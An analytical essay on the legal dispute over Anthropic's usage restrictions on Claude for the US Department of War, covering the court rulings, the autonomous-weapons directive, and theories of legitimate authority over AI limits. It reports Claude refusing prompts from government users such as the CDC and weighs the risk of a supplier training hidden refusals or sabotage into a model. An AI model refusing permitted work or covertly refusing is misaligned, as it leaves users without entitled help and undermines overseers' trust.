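| Why the Department acted | To retaliate for Anthropic's criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
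| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admits encoding restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The question about the overseas operation had then left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

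Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that motive was irrelevant. It read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains. (CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court.)

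Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deliberate subversion by deceptive means, because it lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function." In her view, it was not meant for a contractor that openly enforces the terms of its contract. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

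The majority's point about new versions is serious. The military will want better models, and whoever trains them influences what they will refuse. Testing would catch a model that refuses common requests, but it could miss a refusal that only a rare situation triggers. The same is true of every supplier's models, however, as the government's concession in California implies. Anthropic differed mainly in openly stating the uses it objected to, which makes a refusal more likely but also easier to anticipate.

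The refusals that government users had met came from limits built into the model or its software, not from the two bans. In the incident that the government cited most in California, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts in 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Lin found that the two bans were "purely contractual" and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. They were external authority, like a company's spending policy. The Department's fear makes most sense if it was that Anthropic would train the bans into a later model.

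The courts also disagreed about free speech. The majority, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without any reprisal, and that the Department acted only when negotiations failed. That timeline is good evidence that the refusal triggered the break. But Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one of the things that had raised the risk, which supports Lin. A refused contract term also explains why the Department would stop buying Claude much better than it explains why Hegseth told every military contractor to stop doing any business with Anthropic, though the formal designation was narrower than that announcement. Henderson did not address the question because she thought the law did not authorise the exclusion.

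Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians have backed the request.

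### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" allows

The Department already has a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it last revised in January 2023. The directive defines these weapons as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," a requirement that Oktenli says lacks a mechanism. The Department must also test such weapons realistically, and senior officials must review most of them before development begins and again before any unit receives them. The Deputy Secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

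The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, require a person to approve each strike, or specify how much judgement is appropriate. The United States told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no single level of judgement suits every situation. A ship's captain may exercise enough judgement by switching on a system that shoots down incoming missiles, since the missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot and few civilians are likely to be nearby. Using a drone that searches a city for particular people would seem to require much more judgement.

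Anthropic's ban was therefore stricter than the Department's own rule. Under "all lawful uses", the Department could put Claude in an autonomous weapon that had passed its reviews, but Anthropic's policy ruled this out. The directive is a departmental policy, so the Department can rewrite it without Congress's approval. A supplier that relied on it would be trusting later officials to keep it.

Both rules were forms of external authority. Oktenli wants to back the directive with a check inside the weapon, but engineers building one would still need someone to define "appropriate" for that weapon.

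### The case for elected authority

Voters choose the president, Congress makes the law on surveillance and pays for the armed forces, and courts can review both. Citizens cannot elect or remove Anthropic's managers, or appeal against their usage policy. If a private supplier can veto a lawful operation, its moral views override a decision by people with a mandate to make it. Hegseth made this objection on 27 February when he accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. GARP's condition for legitimate authority over AI, that the people in charge have a mandate, act openly and can be removed, also fits a government department better than a company.

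The argument is also practical, because a commander who has planned an operation around a model needs to know that it will work and cannot renegotiate a contract while troops are in danger. If the Department used models from five suppliers, each with its own moral limits, its planners would have to remember what each model refused to do. According to Lawfare, the government was also concerned about undisclosed guardrails built into Anthropic's products, which planners could not take into account.

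Anthropic accepts part of this. Amodei wrote in February that the Department, and not private companies, makes military decisions.

But a mandate to make military decisions does not obviously entitle the government to any particular company's help. An engineering firm may turn down work on a new weapon even after the government has decided to build it. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that the Department could simply not buy a model that failed to meet its needs. The argument from democracy supports the Department's freedom to choose another supplier much more strongly than it supports penalising the one that refused.

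"Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because the executive's own lawyers usually decide first whether a secret programme is lawful, and a court may not hear about it for years.

### The case for a supplier that declines

Anthropic's best argument about surveillance is that the law lags behind what machines can do. Suppose an agency may lawfully buy location records that phone apps collect. When analysts had to read the records themselves, they could follow perhaps a few hundred people, so lawmakers had little reason to forbid it. A system that combines those records with purchases and social media posts could profile millions, and the law permits this only because nobody could do it when lawmakers wrote the rules. Until Congress updates the law, a supplier that refuses such work protects people from this kind of profiling.

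On weapons, Anthropic relied more on its knowledge of the model. Amodei told the Department that the company had proposed the limits because it understood how its models fail, not because it was second-guessing military expertise.

A company can refuse a use of its model because it considers the use unsafe or because it considers it wrong, and these are different reasons. Whether Claude can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer is a factual question, and the Department's testers may come to know the answer better than Anthropic does. Whether the state should profile millions of citizens is a moral and political question, and skill at training models gives Anthropic no special standing to settle it. But Anthropic does not need special standing to decline to take part, just as a printer does not need it to turn down a pamphlet.

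The printer's refusal matters little because there are other printers. If only one company made a sufficiently capable model, its refusal would in practice determine what the military could do, and the complaint about an unelected veto would be much stronger. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Department had many other vendors. If he was right, Anthropic had no real veto, and the Department had less need to penalise it.

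Whether a company states its limits before the sale also matters, because a buyer who knows them can go elsewhere. A company that trained an undisclosed refusal into a model the military already relied on would be making a military decision in secret. Even Henderson's reading of the law would probably cover such a refusal, but the California court found no articulable reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its model.

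### What would make either side's authority justified

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that someone's authority over you in some matter is normally justified if following their directions would help you act on reasons that already apply to you better than relying on your own judgement would. A captain entering an unfamiliar harbour, for example, already has good reasons to avoid the rocks. If she is less likely to hit them by following a local pilot than by reading the chart herself, the pilot has authority over how she steers, but not over where the ship goes next. The pilot's directions replace her own weighing of the risks rather than adding another opinion to it.

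Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare can be defended in the same way. An officer deciding whether to let Claude choose targets already has reasons to hit military objectives and spare civilians. If she would do this better by following the ban than by judging Claude's reliability herself, the ban has some authority over her. It would lose that authority if the Department's tests gave her a better guide. The ban on surveillance is harder to defend this way because the disagreement is about how much privacy to give up for security, and neither engineers nor generals are clearly better judges of that.

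Critics such as Scott Hershovitz object that Raz's test leaves out how decisions are made. A clever dictator who ran the economy well could pass it, yet citizens could still complain that they had no say. Raz accepts that in some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. If the limits of state surveillance are one of those matters, citizens and their representatives should set them, even if Anthropic or the Department knew better.

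As Stone and Mittelstadt argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, accuracy, fairness and public acceptance do not settle who is entitled to decide either. They also examine philosophers' theories of when a state is legitimate, which rely on consent, on public reason (justification that all reasonable citizens could accept) or on democratic authorisation. They conclude that these theories are poorly suited to automated systems. The Pentagon's dispute illustrates some of the difficulties:

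- **Consent:** the Department and Anthropic can consent to a contract, but the Americans whose data Claude might analyse are not parties to it.
- **Public reason:** officials can publish the reasons for a surveillance programme, but they may be unable to explain why a model picked out one person.
- **Democratic authorisation:** voters authorise a government, and Congress authorises its spending, but neither votes on the thousands of training choices that determine what a model will do.

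The last difficulty affects both the government's case and Anthropic's. A mandate covers the decision to use Claude more clearly than it covers what Claude then does.

### Enforcement can be built in, but justification cannot

Suppose the Department put an authorisation gate between Claude and a weapon, and the gate released the weapon only after a named officer signed an approval. The gate would work equally well if its rules required a signature from Anthropic, or from a general who had just overthrown the government. Permissive action links also work for whoever holds the code.

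In Raz's terms, a gate does not exercise authority. An authority gives people a reason to act differently, and they can understand it and still disobey, whereas a gate takes away that option. A gate can therefore stop an agent that ignores instructions, but the fact that it stopped something is no evidence that anyone was entitled to stop it.

A gate can drop a rule when it expires or when a court annuls it, but somebody has to interpret the court's decision. On 27 August a judge set aside Hegseth's designation of Anthropic under one law. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports that Michael announced on 3 September that Anthropic was still a designated risk. The ruling and the announcement could both be correct, because the designation under a second law was still in force. Purchasing software set up to block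 Anthropic's products because of the designation could have applied either answer instantly, but a lawyer would first have had to specify which purchases each law covered.

The objection that legitimacy cannot be built into a machine is therefore right, and the presence of a gate should not be treated as proof that the limit behind it is legitimate. But this is not an argument against gates, since a written policy does not justify itself either.

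### Rules that leave no room to disobey

Enforcement by code creates a further problem, even when the right people wrote the rule. Someone who thinks a written rule is mistaken can break it and defend herself afterwards. A driver who speeds to a hospital with a dying passenger may persuade a court to excuse her, or the police may decide not to charge her. If the car's software stops her from exceeding the limit, she can argue for an exception only after the passenger has died.

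The CDC's staff had a mild version of this problem. They presumably had good professional reasons for the prompts that Claude refused, but they could not proceed and justify themselves later. They had to wait for Anthropic and its partners to arrange suitable access. They could at least complain to someone, which a member of the public might not be able to do.

Roger Brownsword, a legal scholar, worries that when technology makes wrongdoing impossible, it also takes away people's chance to do the right thing because it is right. This loss seems small when a gate blocks a fraudulent payment, but larger if software takes over decisions that soldiers and officials ought to make conscientiously.

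The opposite danger is a machine that never disobeys. American soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, and some refuse lawful orders they think are wrong and accept the punishment. A government that wants to repress its citizens needs thousands of people to cooperate, and some may refuse. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance reduce the number of people it needs.

A model trained to refuse is a poor substitute for a soldier's conscience. Soldiers each make their own judgement, but copies of one model tend to respond in the same way. The supplier shapes that response, so if the supplier is mistaken, every copy is likely to make the same mistake.

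A designer can allow justified exceptions by adding an emergency override that records who used it and why. This weakens prevention somewhat, because a person who misuses the override is held accountable only afterwards. It also reopens the original dispute, because someone must decide who may grant an exception. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Department in December 2025 to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. Such a call would have been a kind of appeal, but Michael described it as giving Anthropic "an approval role in the operational decision chain". If the Secretary heard the appeals instead, the Department would be judging its own requests. A judge would be more independent, but could rarely rule in the few minutes a military operation might allow.
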